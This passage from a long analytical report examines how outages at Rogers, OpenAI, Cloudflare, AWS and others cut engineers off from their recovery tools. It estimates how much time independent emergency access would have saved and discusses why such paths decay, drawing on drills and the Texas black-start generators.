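The evidence that the fixes are in place comes mostly from Rogers. Morin (2024), writing for the regulator in *Telecom*, said that the measures had addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers had confirmed it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations. He ordered a progress report within a year. According to letters summarised in the case file, CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers again confirmed in July 2025 that it had fully implemented the measures, and wrote in July 2026 that they continued to work.

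CRTC staff accepted the first of these letters in December 2025. Baggley (2025), in *Telecom*, recognised Rogers's progress and asked for another report because work on the core would continue in 2026. Neither Morin nor Baggley mentions a new inspection. Xona's consultants questioned Rogers's staff over several rounds, so their findings on the management network are stronger evidence than the later assurances, but the consultants also relied largely on what the company told them.

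### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its other services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its control plane assigns programs to machines, and one part of the control plane, the API server, receives instructions from engineers and programs.

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program on its clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the program made every machine send expensive requests to the API server, and that the cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. If a cluster has n machines and each request costs an amount c for every machine in it, the total load is

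n × cn = cn²

A cluster 100 times as large therefore has 10,000 times the load. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) gives a likely reason why the requests created so much load. A monitoring program often asks which programs are running on its own machine, but Kubernetes doesn't index them by machine, so the system may have to list every program in the cluster and discard most of the results. Mauskop works at Render, which hosts other firms' software on Kubernetes.

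OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the fault affected only clusters above a certain size. Engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the program would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

Saved addresses then hid the fault. OpenAI's programs found one another through a name lookup service that depended on the control plane, but they could keep working with saved addresses until these expired over the next 20 minutes. The installation ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and for most of that time the service health measures OpenAI was watching still looked normal. Customers noticed minor problems at 3:16 and the worst of the outage at 3:40, 20 minutes after the installation reached the last cluster. As the saved addresses expired, machines also sent a surge of new lookups, adding to the load on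 the control plane.

Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and they had identified the cause by 3:16, while the installation was still running. To fix the fault they had to remove the monitoring program, which meant sending an instruction that the API server was too busy to process. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee engineers access when the rest of the cluster was overloading the control plane.

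They tried three ways of getting back in at the same time:

- They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer machines were sending requests. If the load grows with n², removing half the machines cuts it to a quarter.
- They blocked network access to the administrative interface, which stopped new requests and gave the API servers time to recover.
- They gave the API servers more capacity, so that these could work through the waiting requests and accept the instruction to remove the program.

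Together these attempts restored enough control, though OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after engineers had found the cause. Some others needed more manual work because many services were restarting and downloading files at once. The last cluster recovered at 7:38, four hours and 22 minutes after customers first noticed trouble.

Mauskop thinks OpenAI's explanation of the DNS failure is slightly wrong. In Kubernetes, the DNS servers need the control plane when they start, but afterwards they can answer from memory. Render's engineers learned this in January 2022, when they restarted the control-plane machines in a Frankfurt cluster during an outage. The DNS servers ran on the same machines and could not start again, which turned a partial failure into a complete one.

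A common installation tool puts the lookup servers there by default, and Mauskop suspects that OpenAI did the same. If so, adding capacity to the API servers may have restarted the lookup servers and made the outage worse. This is an outsider's inference, but Render's later experience supports the general point. After Render moved its lookup servers to other machines, a monitoring program overloaded several of its control planes in May 2024, but this time customers' services kept running.

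OpenAI promised five remedies. It would roll out changes gradually while monitoring both clusters and services, and test what happens when a cluster loses its control plane. It would build break-glass access to the API servers that works "in any circumstances". It would also stop its services from depending on the control plane for lookups, and make clusters restart faster. The break-glass access would let engineers act sooner, and the change to lookups would reduce the effect on customers while they waited for a repair. OpenAI set no deadlines, and its write-up describes planned measures without evidence that anyone had used them.

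### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare delivers websites for other companies and filters out attacks on them. On 18 November 2025 it changed the permissions on a database, which caused an automatic query to return duplicate entries. The query produced a file for Cloudflare's bot filter, and the duplicates took the file over a built-in limit of 200 entries. The software that handles web traffic crashed when it tried to load the file. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, dates the first errors to 11:28 UTC.

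Cloudflare was updating the database in stages and rebuilding the file every five minutes, so some versions were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led responders to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's public status page then went down too, by coincidence. The page ran on another company's equipment and shared nothing with Cloudflare's network, so some of the team took its failure as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

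Customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because its login page uses Turnstile, the company's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile would not load. Customers who were already logged in, or whose programs had their own access tokens, could still change their settings. The others had to wait, even if they needed to make changes to keep their websites online. Many companies also use Cloudflare Access to log their staff into internal systems. Most people who tried to log in through it could not, though existing sessions kept working.

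Prince says almost nothing about whether Cloudflare's staff had trouble getting access, and none of his four follow-up measures addresses it. A month later, after a second, shorter outage on 5 December, Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and that some internal systems were also down. The company protects its tools with its own security products, so a fault in its network can also block the people trying to fix it. It had break-glass access, but Cloudflare later explained that only a handful of people could use it and that it covered few tools.

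At 13:05 responders worked around the fault by using internal bypasses to move Access and a storage service called Workers KV onto an older version of the traffic software, which the bad file affected less. Dashboard logins resumed five minutes later. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the cause. It stopped new files from being produced at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide at 14:30.

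Ten minutes later the dashboard had problems again, because a backlog of login attempts had overloaded it. Adding enough capacity took until about 15:30. Customers had trouble logging in for two and a half hours in total, a third of it after the main fault was over. The last affected service recovered at 17:06, five hours and 38 minutes after the first errors.

Cloudflare then audited the tools its engineers need to observe, debug and change its systems. It built backup authorisation for 18 important services, along with emergency scripts and proxies, and gave more people access to them. It has also held a drill and written new coding rules. The number 18 is hard to judge because Cloudflare doesn't say how many services its engineers might need in an outage. Cloudflare also doesn't say in its 2026 account whether customers can now log in to the dashboard when Turnstile is down.

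### Unable to diagnose, unable to act

| | Rogers | OpenAI | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped or slowed the repair | No management network, few working phones, no logs at first | API server too busy to accept the fix | Staff locked out of some tools; symptoms resembled an attack |
| Time to find the cause | About 14 hours | 3 minutes from the first alert | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| From finding the cause to the first results of the fix | Nearly 2 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes | 53 minutes |
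| Total length | 26 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 22 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

Rogers spent more than half of its outage looking for the cause. Its engineers could not see what had failed or reach the equipment, and many could not talk to one another. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of their outage before most customers noticed anything, but were then unable to act on it for over an hour. Cloudflare's team could see the errors but misread them, and then took almost another hour to apply the fix.

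An out-of-band network was the obvious safeguard for Rogers because it would have let engineers read the logs and enter corrections from home. It would probably have done little for OpenAI, whose API server was too overloaded to respond to engineers by any route. A break-glass login would not have been enough either if their commands still had to wait behind thousands of requests from the monitoring program. They needed API server capacity reserved for them, or a way to stop the monitoring program without going through the API server. For Cloudflare, the useful addition was a second way for engineers to prove their identity.

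This complicates the earlier calculation, in which β was the share of outages that also disable the recovery path. The same path can have a low β for broken routers and a β close to 1 for an overloaded control plane. Rogers's new management network makes a repeat of the July 2022 outage much less likely to leave its engineers without access, but it is little indication of how they would cope if the network worked but the system at the other end did not respond.

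### How much time an independent path would have saved

Rogers took 14 hours to find the cause of its outage. If engineers could start looking only once they regained access to their equipment, immediate access would have saved them the time they spent locked out. Xona Partners say only that Rogers lost access for "several hours". Staff took two hours to reach the operations centre, and the extra SIM cards went out after nearly five, so the saving would probably have been between two and five hours, or a little more.

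Immediate access might also have shortened the diagnosis. An engineer who saw the logs minutes after deleting a filter might have suspected the filter, which could have saved Rogers most of the 14 hours. But its technicians had two suspect changes to choose between and were looking at the wrong routers, and a better connection would not have corrected either problem. After the diagnosis, restoration took another 12 hours, much of it spent bringing customers back gradually. An independent path could therefore have saved Rogers between two and about 13 hours, and would probably still have left an outage of half a day.

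The minimum time OpenAI could have saved is easier to estimate. If engineers could have removed the monitoring program by 3:26, within ten minutes of finding the cause, the first cluster might have recovered about 70 minutes earlier. Many machines would still have had working saved addresses then, so the delay that hid the fault would also have given engineers time to fix it. Some clusters might never have failed visibly, and the outage might have lasted only minutes. A reasonable range for the time saved is one to four hours.

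Cloudflare says that access problems made both its November and December outages worse, but not by how much, so better access might have saved almost no time. In November, it could have saved at most 53 minutes if the problems delayed only the final repair, but perhaps two hours or more if they also slowed the investigation. The December outage lasted only about 25 minutes, so better access could not have saved more than that.

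The earlier break-even example assumed that access would shorten an outage by 12 hours. Only Rogers's case comes near that figure, and only on the most favourable reading. If access saves five hours, the example's $50,000-a-year path breaks even when an hour of outage costs about $47,000. If it saves one hour, the break-even cost is about $234,000 an hour. Large operators may well lose that much. Rogers credited its customers with about C$150 million, nearly C$6 million for each hour of the outage, although the credit was a flat five days' fees and might have been the same for a shorter outage. A mid-sized retailer should assume a saving closer to OpenAI's than to Rogers's when it decides what to spend.

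These ranges are wide partly because of what the companies chose to publish. Much of Xona's timeline is blacked out, including most entries between hours six and fifteen, when engineers were searching for the cause. CRTC's *Telecom*, a staff letter on the redactions, explains that attackers could use such details to damage the network, and that publishing them for Rogers alone would be unfair to it. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a network's layout, but a weaker one for withholding the hour at which staff regained access.

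Cloudflare's accounts of its outage differ. Prince's post alone gives the impression that the outage locked out customers but not staff. His timeline has the main disruption lasting about three hours, while the December plan gives the outage's length as two hours and ten minutes. A company can count from the first error or from when most traffic failed, and that choice changes the estimate of time saved.

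To measure the value of an independent path, outside readers need to know when responders lost access, when they regained it and when they understood the fault. OpenAI, Rogers and Cloudflare have all published at least roughly when they understood the fault. OpenAI's first cluster recovered at 4:36, which is a fair guide to when its engineers regained access, because clusters began to recover as soon as engineers got back in. Rogers and Cloudflare have published no time that indicates when their staff regained access.

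## The October 2025 AWS outage as a test of static stability

On 19 and 20 October 2025, many AWS services in Northern Virginia failed or slowed down over a period of 14 and a half hours. For most of that time, customers could not reliably start new virtual servers, but their existing servers kept running. The main source on the outage is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), and the times below are in Pacific time, as AWS gives them.

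### An empty address record

DynamoDB is a database that many AWS services and customers depend on. Programs find it through Route 53, AWS's name lookup service, which returns the addresses of load balancers that pass requests to the database. The set of load balancers keeps changing, so AWS updates the addresses in Route 53 automatically. One program, the DNS Planner, draws up plans listing the load balancers to use, and another, the DNS Enactor, writes each plan into Route 53.

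AWS designed the Enactor with minimal dependencies so that it could help the system recover "in any scenario". Three copies work independently in three Availability Zones. The fault came from an unlikely overlap between two of them, shown here with invented plan numbers:

1. Copy A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan applied. It is, so A starts writing it to one address record after another, but runs into unusually long delays.
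2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans. Copy B picks up plan 110 and quickly writes it to every record.
3. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. It made its only check at the start, and that check is now out of date.
4. B deletes all plans much older than 110. Plan 100 is one of them, and deleting it removes every address from the main record.

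From 11:48 p.m., programs could not look up DynamoDB's main address in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every copy of the Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it.

Having few dependencies protects a component from other systems' failures but not from its own bugs. The third copy of the Enactor didn't help because it worked on the same records and was stuck in the same way. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on.

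### Running servers and expired leases

EC2's control plane also depends on DynamoDB. Each physical machine that hosts virtual servers holds a lease from a manager program. The program checks the machine every few minutes and cannot complete the check without DynamoDB. After 11:48 the checks failed and the leases slowly ran out.

According to AWS, virtual servers that customers had started before the outage stayed healthy throughout. An expired lease did not stop them, because it only prevents the physical machine from accepting new virtual servers and the existing ones from changing state. The retailer's order database needed a stricter lease, because two active copies could have accepted conflicting orders. AWS's rule may still have surprised some customers, because Weiss and Furr wrote that a virtual server can reboot without the control plane, but the October summary lists reboots among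 the changes that the lease tracks.

Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m., and the managers began setting up new leases across the region. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before the managers could finish them, which added more attempts to the queue.

As an invented example of how a manager can get stuck like this, suppose 10,000 machines are waiting, the manager handles ten a second in order, and each attempt times out after five minutes. In the first five minutes it sets up 3,000 leases. The other 7,000 attempts time out and those machines queue again, but the manager still spends nearly 12 minutes working through the expired attempts. By then the new ones have timed out too. If it accepted no more than 3,000 machines at a time, it could get through all 10,000 in about 17 minutes.

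AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. After trying several other measures, its engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease. New virtual servers could start again, but they lacked working network connections because the program that distributes network settings had its own backlog.

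| What held up new launches | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty address record | 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers repaired the record |
| Expired leases | 3 hours 3 minutes | Engineers limited incoming work and restarted managers |
| Backlog of network settings | 5 hours 8 minutes | Engineers reduced the load |
| Temporary limits on requests | 3 hours 14 minutes | Engineers lifted the limits gradually |

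The original fault accounts for less than a fifth of these 14 hours. The earlier example of spare servers assumed that launching replacements could take five hours if the control plane failed along with a zone. In October, launches took nearly 11 hours to return to normal. With that delay, the spares in the example would break even at a disruption cost of about $3,300 an hour, down from $7,200.

*Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar problem at Microsoft in February 2026. A faulty maintenance job blocked access to files that new virtual servers need. When engineers restored access, the backlog of requests overwhelmed a service that lets software log in to other systems, first in the East US region and then, through automatic retries, in West US. Engineers added capacity twice, but the backlog overwhelmed the service both times. It recovered only after they removed all its traffic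 and gradually let requests back in.

### Running services that needed new servers

Some AWS services that were running when the outage began needed to launch servers to stay healthy. One was Redshift, which analyses large amounts of data on clusters of servers. If a server's credentials expire before Redshift can refresh them, Redshift automatically replaces the server. During the outage the replacements could not start, and the clusters waiting for them could not answer queries.

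Engineers stopped this backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. The first replacement servers started at 2:46 p.m., after AWS's official end of the outage at 2:20. The last clusters came back at 4:05 the next morning, more than 28 hours after the trouble began. An automatic repair meant for one broken server had disabled whole clusters because it was designed as if a new server would always be available.

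Network load balancers, which share traffic among a customer's servers, had trouble from 5:30 a.m. The system that checks their health was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks therefore failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Results alternated between failing and healthy, so the system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This work slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover, which took whole zones out of service for some load balancers.

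Customers saw connection errors unless their remaining zones could carry the full load. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 and switched off automatic failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy capacity back. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Health checks can redirect traffic without the control plane, as AWS recommends, but in this outage they removed healthy capacity in response to false alarms.

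The false alarms also affected Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' code on demand. Starting at 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused some of its internal servers to be terminated, and Lambda could not launch enough new ones. AWS held back work that could wait, leaving the remaining capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. It restored enough capacity by 11:27 a.m.

AWS customers' products had the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks warned in its *Incident Notification* (2025) that its existing cloud firewalls might drop traffic because they could not add servers as traffic grew.

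PlanetScale, a company that hosts databases, fared better. According to the company's own incident report (Crowley, 2025), its control plane failed almost completely, but customers' databases kept their capacity and connections throughout this phase, so engineers could investigate without making any changes. The control plane failed because of a chain of dependencies. To create or resize a database, PlanetScale needed its own service for distributing secrets. That service needed AWS's storage, the storage needed AWS's temporary credentials, and these needed DynamoDB.

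By about 3 a.m., PlanetScale's engineers had a more urgent problem, a shortage of routing capacity. Each night, some large customers shrink the part of their system that routes queries, then expand it in the morning. Static stability had preserved only their overnight capacity. With Monday morning approaching on the US East Coast, some of them faced their busiest hours of the week with less than half the routing capacity of a week earlier. To get through the day with the servers it had, PlanetScale stopped creating databases in the region, postponed backups that needed an extra server, and kept servers it would normally have shut down. The most important step was to pack the routing programs more tightly onto existing servers.

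### Logins and repair tools

The outage also affected logins to the AWS console, the website where customers manage their systems, until 1:25 a.m. In Northern Virginia, ordinary user logins often failed, and customers who had set up AWS's single sign-on service there could not use it. Some logins to the console in other regions also failed, including the root login, which comes with each AWS account and has full control of it, and logins that companies had routed through AWS's general sign-in address. A company with all its servers in Frankfurt could therefore have had trouble using its root login as an emergency credential.

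Redshift had a similar hidden dependency. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not run queries with their AWS user logins, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a service in Virginia. Logins stored in the cluster still worked, as did the emergency account on the retailer's router.

AWS's support website failed over to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers. AWS had designed the website to bypass the system that holds account information if that system's responses failed. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid responses, and the website acted on them. Customers could not open or view support cases until 2:40 a.m.

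AWS's engineers had trouble with their own tools as well. They identified the cause at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage. By 1:15, a temporary fix had reconnected some internal services to DynamoDB and repaired "key internal tooling that unblocked further recovery". Some of the tools needed to repair DynamoDB therefore seem to have depended on it, even though AWS had kept the Enactor's dependencies to a minimum. AWS doesn't name the tools or explain how engineers got around the problem.

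Having the tools would have saved at most 37 minutes if their absence delayed only the repair, or 87 minutes if it also slowed the diagnosis. The indirect saving might have been larger, because leases were expiring throughout. A repair an hour earlier would have left fewer machines waiting for new leases, and the managers might have been able to handle them.

### How far AWS's account can be trusted

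The outage is good evidence that servers can run for 14 hours while the system that launches them is broken. It is weaker evidence that customers' services can keep working, because an online shop that depends on DynamoDB can fail when DynamoDB does, even if the shop's servers are healthy. Slack, Snapchat and Atlassian had problems that day, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

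AWS's statement that running servers were not affected is also hard to check. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, saw AWS's edge equipment dropping data within about a minute of the official start of the outage, then widespread timeouts about an hour later. This supports AWS's timing, but an outside monitor can't easily distinguish a stopped server from one running without its database.

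Crowley raises a more direct doubt. He reports that from about 7:30 a.m. until around noon, some of PlanetScale's database servers could be reached from the internet but could not communicate with servers in other Availability Zones. A significant share of some customers' queries failed. AWS's summary mentions network problems for new servers and load balancers, but no break between zones. Both accounts could be right if the affected database servers were new, but Crowley doesn't give their age. He also can't say exactly when the problem began, because queries may have dropped off for other reasons. AWS's status updates that day, as summarised by Converge Digest, did mention network connectivity failures affecting several major services.

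AWS's summary also omits the share of launches that failed and the number of Redshift clusters that got stuck. It is unclear about when launches recovered, since it gives 5:28, 10:37 and 12:01 each as the start of some kind of recovery. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asks why one Enactor slowed down, why the clean-up could delete live records, and whether the same overlap had happened before. AWS says the clean-up deleted the plan because it was old, but doesn't explain why the software allowed it to delete a plan in use.

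Selection bias is a smaller problem here than with most outage reports. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has a broad and significant impact on customers and a significant percentage of control-plane requests fail. A large control-plane failure should therefore produce a report even if customers' servers keep running. But AWS lists only 18 summaries from 2011 to 2025, and smaller failures may leave no public record of whether static stability worked.

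### When other control planes failed

Cloudflare had a longer control-plane failure in November 2023. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, traces it to a power loss at an Oregon data centre. Customers had trouble changing their settings and lost access to analytics, but Cloudflare's worldwide network kept delivering and protecting their websites. Most of the control plane was back in about six hours, and everything was back after about 41.

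The control plane should have survived, because Cloudflare had spread its critical parts over three data centres. But some of those parts needed two data-processing programs that ran only in the data centre that lost power. Cloudflare had tested losing each of the other two, and both together, but had never tested losing all of the third. Its engineers could not reach the routers there through out-of-band management and had to send people to the site. When they moved services to a backup site in Europe, a surge of repeated requests overwhelmed those services until the engineers limited the requests.

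The same building lost power again in March 2024. By then Cloudflare had redesigned its configuration databases to fail over automatically, added capacity and rehearsed losing the building. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that customers could log in and change settings again after seven minutes, without anyone intervening. Traffic was unaffected both times. The improvement was in the control plane, which Cloudflare had time to fix because its network had kept running during the first outage.

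Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, had much less time in May 2026. According to Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway's account, which shut down the control plane. Programs on Railway's own machines and on AWS stayed up, and traffic still reached them because machines at the edge of the network had saved the routes. The timeline shows that these routes began to expire within 15 minutes, although Khanduri and De Arkland also write that the network kept operating for an hour. Eventually customers could not reach any program on Railway in any region, even though many were still running. Google restored access to the account within minutes, but network traffic did not return until about three hours after the first routes expired.

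Railway had tested its network control plane against the loss of several machines and components, but the suspension removed all of it at once. Its engineers are now changing the system so that finding routes doesn't depend on Google Cloud. Letting the edge machines keep expired routes when they couldn't get new ones would also have helped, though it might have sent some traffic to programs that had moved.

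A short failure doesn't test this kind of expiry. Kong's *Partial Outage on Konnect Control Plane* (2026) describes about 20 minutes in February 2026 when configuration changes did not reach the machines carrying customers' traffic. Existing traffic continued normally, but Railway's traffic probably would have too for much of that time.

Microsoft's gateways could fall back on saved settings, but were slow to do so. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a wave of updates restarted many of the gateways that connect companies' private networks to Azure. The restarted gateways all requested their settings from a control plane that was already running slowly, and overloaded it. Azure marked some gateways as healthy before they had their routes back, then restarted their backups, so some companies lost the connection altogether.

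After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded the last good settings from their own storage and reconnected. All had done so by 22:36 UTC, more than three and a half hours before engineers finished repairing the control plane. If the gateways had used their saved settings immediately, most of the lost connectivity might have been avoided, though a gateway that waits too briefly could load old routes after a short delay. Microsoft plans to update the second gateway in a pair only after the first has its routes back, but its published list of fixes doesn't include a shorter wait.

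## Why emergency paths decay, and what drills and audits find

Microsoft's gateways recovered by loading their saved settings, but some emergency arrangements go unused for so long that nobody knows whether they work or how to use them. Google ran into several such problems on 27 September 2012, when an internal tool had its first outage in five years.

### A smart card, a safe and a power drill

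The tool was a password manager in which employees shared logins for outside services, including the wifi on the company's commuter buses. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to an email telling thousands of employees that the wifi password had changed. So many people looked up the new password that the tool's main copy stopped responding. The load balancer sent the traffic to the second copy, which failed in the same way.

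Google had built the password manager for a small group of system administrators and supported it only on a best-effort basis. The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of it and tried to restart it, but a restart required a smart card, and the cards were locked in office safes. Staff in Australia couldn't open their safe because the combination was stored in the failed password manager.

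A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there, but the card inside produced an error message. The Australian team then spent an hour opening their own safe with a power drill, and their cards produced the same error. After another hour, someone realised that a green light on the card reader didn't mean the card was in correctly. The team turned the card over and the service restarted.

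Drilling open the Australian safe was unnecessary, because the Californian card would have worked if inserted the right way up. One practice restart in the previous five years would probably have exposed the need for a smart card, the safe's circular dependency and the misleading light.

### How a working path stops working

Like the hidden faults in the earlier formula, a limit on what a recovery tool can handle may go unnoticed until an emergency. Google's *Emergency Response* describes one such limit. Faulty automation wiped the disks of machines at the company's small server sites around the world. Engineers moved users' traffic to larger sites within an hour, but the system for reinstalling machines could not handle thousands at once, partly because a software fault restricted each of the system's workers to two jobs at a time. The fault had presumably caused little trouble when only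 a few machines needed reinstalling. Restoring most of the capacity took three days.

Some paths fail because time passes. Joyner and colleagues give the example of a recovery that replays old, digitally signed transactions and fails because the certificates behind the signatures have expired. Developers sometimes choose an expiry date so distant that someone else will have to deal with it, and by then that person may not know the date exists.

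People also add dependencies without meaning to. Someone at Google stored a safe combination in the password manager because secrets were normally kept there. In February 2017, a fault in Google's login system signed millions of users out of their devices and services. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, reports that response teams had expected to coordinate over Google's own chat and video tools, which the fault had also affected. Full recovery took about 12 hours.

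Security work removes bypasses, usually for good reasons. The smart card protected a store of passwords, and Microsoft's second-factor rule protects emergency accounts from thieves. At Facebook in 2021, physical security at the data centres slowed the engineers who had gone there to repair the network by hand. Each measure improves everyday security but makes emergencies last longer, and the team that introduces it may never have to respond to one.

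Emergency paths also decay when the staff who know how to use them leave. Suppose three people at the retailer know how to use the emergency line, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. After five years, there is a 30% chance that all three have gone, even if the line still works. There is less published evidence for this cause than for the others. The engineer on call in 2012 had no experience with the password manager's failures, but the tool had never failed before, so there may have been no experts to lose.

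### Drifting towards the edge

Cost-cutting is harder to connect to a particular failure. Tests of a separate path are easy to cut, as the earlier example showed, because a manager can report the saving immediately and will probably see no harm for years.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, built a general theory around this kind of pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving within a space that has three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation fails financially, beyond another its staff have an unacceptable workload, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both move the work towards the edge of safe operation.

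Backups can make this drift harder to notice, because removing one of several layers of protection has no immediate effect. Whether it was safe to remove also depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. At the retailer, the network team might postpone a test of the emergency line, the security team might delete an old local account, and the finance team might cancel a modem contract. Each could reasonably assume that the other safeguards were still there.

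Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's equipment, its cargo, passenger numbers, the harbour and the timetable had reduced the margin of safety. People in different organisations had made these decisions at different times, and few could have seen their combined effect. He argues that preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident until another mistake set it off.

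The main weakness of this theory is its evidence. Rasmussen relies heavily on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators looking back from a disaster will nearly always find broken rules because, as Rasmussen points out, people hardly ever follow rules exactly. Organisations that break the same rules without an accident receive much less scrutiny. Some safety researchers dismiss "drift into failure" as mystifying.

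*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real organisations behave this way. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) argues more broadly that safety researchers have stopped competing on evidence, and recommends studying ordinary work instead of accidents. For emergency paths, that would mean recording which tests teams skip and why, before anything goes wrong.

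Random equipment failure is a simpler explanation for a dead emergency line. An untested line will eventually fail even in a company with no pressure to cut costs, so finding one dead line is not evidence of drift. Better evidence would be teams skipping more tests when budgets are tight or deadlines are close.

If random faults are the main problem, a company can solve most of it with a testing schedule. If Rasmussen is right, the schedule will come under the same pressure as everything else, so somebody with enough authority has to protect it.

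### What exercises reveal at Google and Cloudflare

Google deliberately breaks parts of its own systems to see what happens. Most of these exercises go roughly as planned, and engineers find and fix some weaknesses. Google gives a detailed account of one that went badly.

Engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, staff and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the exercise and tried to undo the change, but the undo procedure didn't work because nobody had tested it. They restored access within an hour, partly with a different method they had tested.

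The exercise exposed unexpected dependencies, a software flaw behind them and a broken undo procedure. Engineers also weren't following the incident response process, which had been introduced only weeks earlier and wasn't yet widely known. Google now requires thorough testing of the undo procedure before exercises this large and repeats the database test periodically. When the disk-wiping incident happened about a year later, engineers quickly followed the response process. Practice probably helped, though Google also had a year of real incidents to learn from.

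Google used its backup access in a real outage one Friday, when a faulty configuration change made nearly all of its outward-facing systems and many internal tools crash repeatedly. Some engineers went to its panic rooms, which have their own access to the live systems. The backup chat systems and command-line tools worked, but Google concluded that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

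Luck also helped, because the engineer who had made the change happened to be watching a chat channel, saw colleagues complaining about their access and reversed the change within five minutes. If the crashes had lasted longer, losing the usual troubleshooting tools would have severely hindered the repair.

A recovery procedure can also make an outage worse. During a 15-minute global YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky method of shedding excess traffic, which set off further failures. Walcer and colleagues conclude that staff should practise such procedures beforehand, to check that the procedures work and that they know how to carry them out.

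Cloudflare held its drill on 7 April 2026, after smaller exercises with individual teams, and reports that more than 200 people practised using the new emergency access. A separate communications team rehearsed keeping customers informed, because what engineers saw during past outages had not always reached customers as clear updates.

The drill shows that Cloudflare now practises emergency access on a large scale, but not how reliable that access is. The company's account doesn't include what failed, how long people took to get in or how often it will repeat the drill. Even if all 18 of the new backup routes had worked that day, a failure rate of up to 15% per route would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level, assuming the routes fail independently.

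### Restart generators in the Texas freeze

Many power stations need outside electricity to start, so after a total blackout each of them would need another station to be running first. To break this circular dependency, grid operators keep "black start" generators, which can start without outside power and then help to start the others.

Texas nearly needed its black-start generators during a severe freeze in February 2021. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell to a level that power stations could tolerate for only nine minutes, and stayed there for about half that time. If it hadn't recovered, about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation would have shut down, which could have blacked out the whole grid. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, an official inquiry involving the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, checked how the state's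 28 black-start generators performed.

| What the count includes | Generators, out of 28 | Share of generators | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any outage, reduced output or failed start during the freeze | 23 | 82% | 83% |
| Any of these problems at 1:45 a.m. on 15 February | 6 | 21% | 14% |
| Completely unavailable at 1:45 a.m. on 15 February | 4 | 14% | 10% |

The 82% figure covers the whole event, so a generator that failed briefly on a quiet day counts the same as one that was out all week. At the moment of greatest danger, between 10% and 21% of the generators were unavailable, depending on how reduced output is counted. That share is the closest equivalent to u, the chance that responders have no access when they need it. It was measured on only one night, and because the blackout never came, nobody learned whether the other generators could have restarted the grid.

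The Wall Street Journal's *Texas Is Pressed to Do More To Prepare for Power Collapse* quoted an earlier official count, in which 15 of the 28 generators were unavailable at times. The counts of 15 and 23 may differ partly because only one includes generators running at reduced output.

The generators also shared a cause of failure with the grid they were supposed to restore. All 28 ran mainly on natural gas, and 46% had problems because equipment froze or fuel ran short. Some could also burn oil, but that didn't protect them all. These dual-fuel generators accounted for 1,134 of the 1,478 MW that NERC attributes to fuel problems, though they may have been larger or more numerous than the others.

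In the Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*, Rice University engineering professor Daniel Cohan said that being available 99% of the time is no help if the generator is out during the most critical hours. Likewise, an emergency login is no help if it fails during an outage, even if it works every other day.

A follow-up study, FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), found weaknesses in the restart plan itself. The Texas grid operator had confirmed by simulation that it had enough black-start generators, but the simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout a blackout. The gas industry needs electricity to produce and deliver gas.

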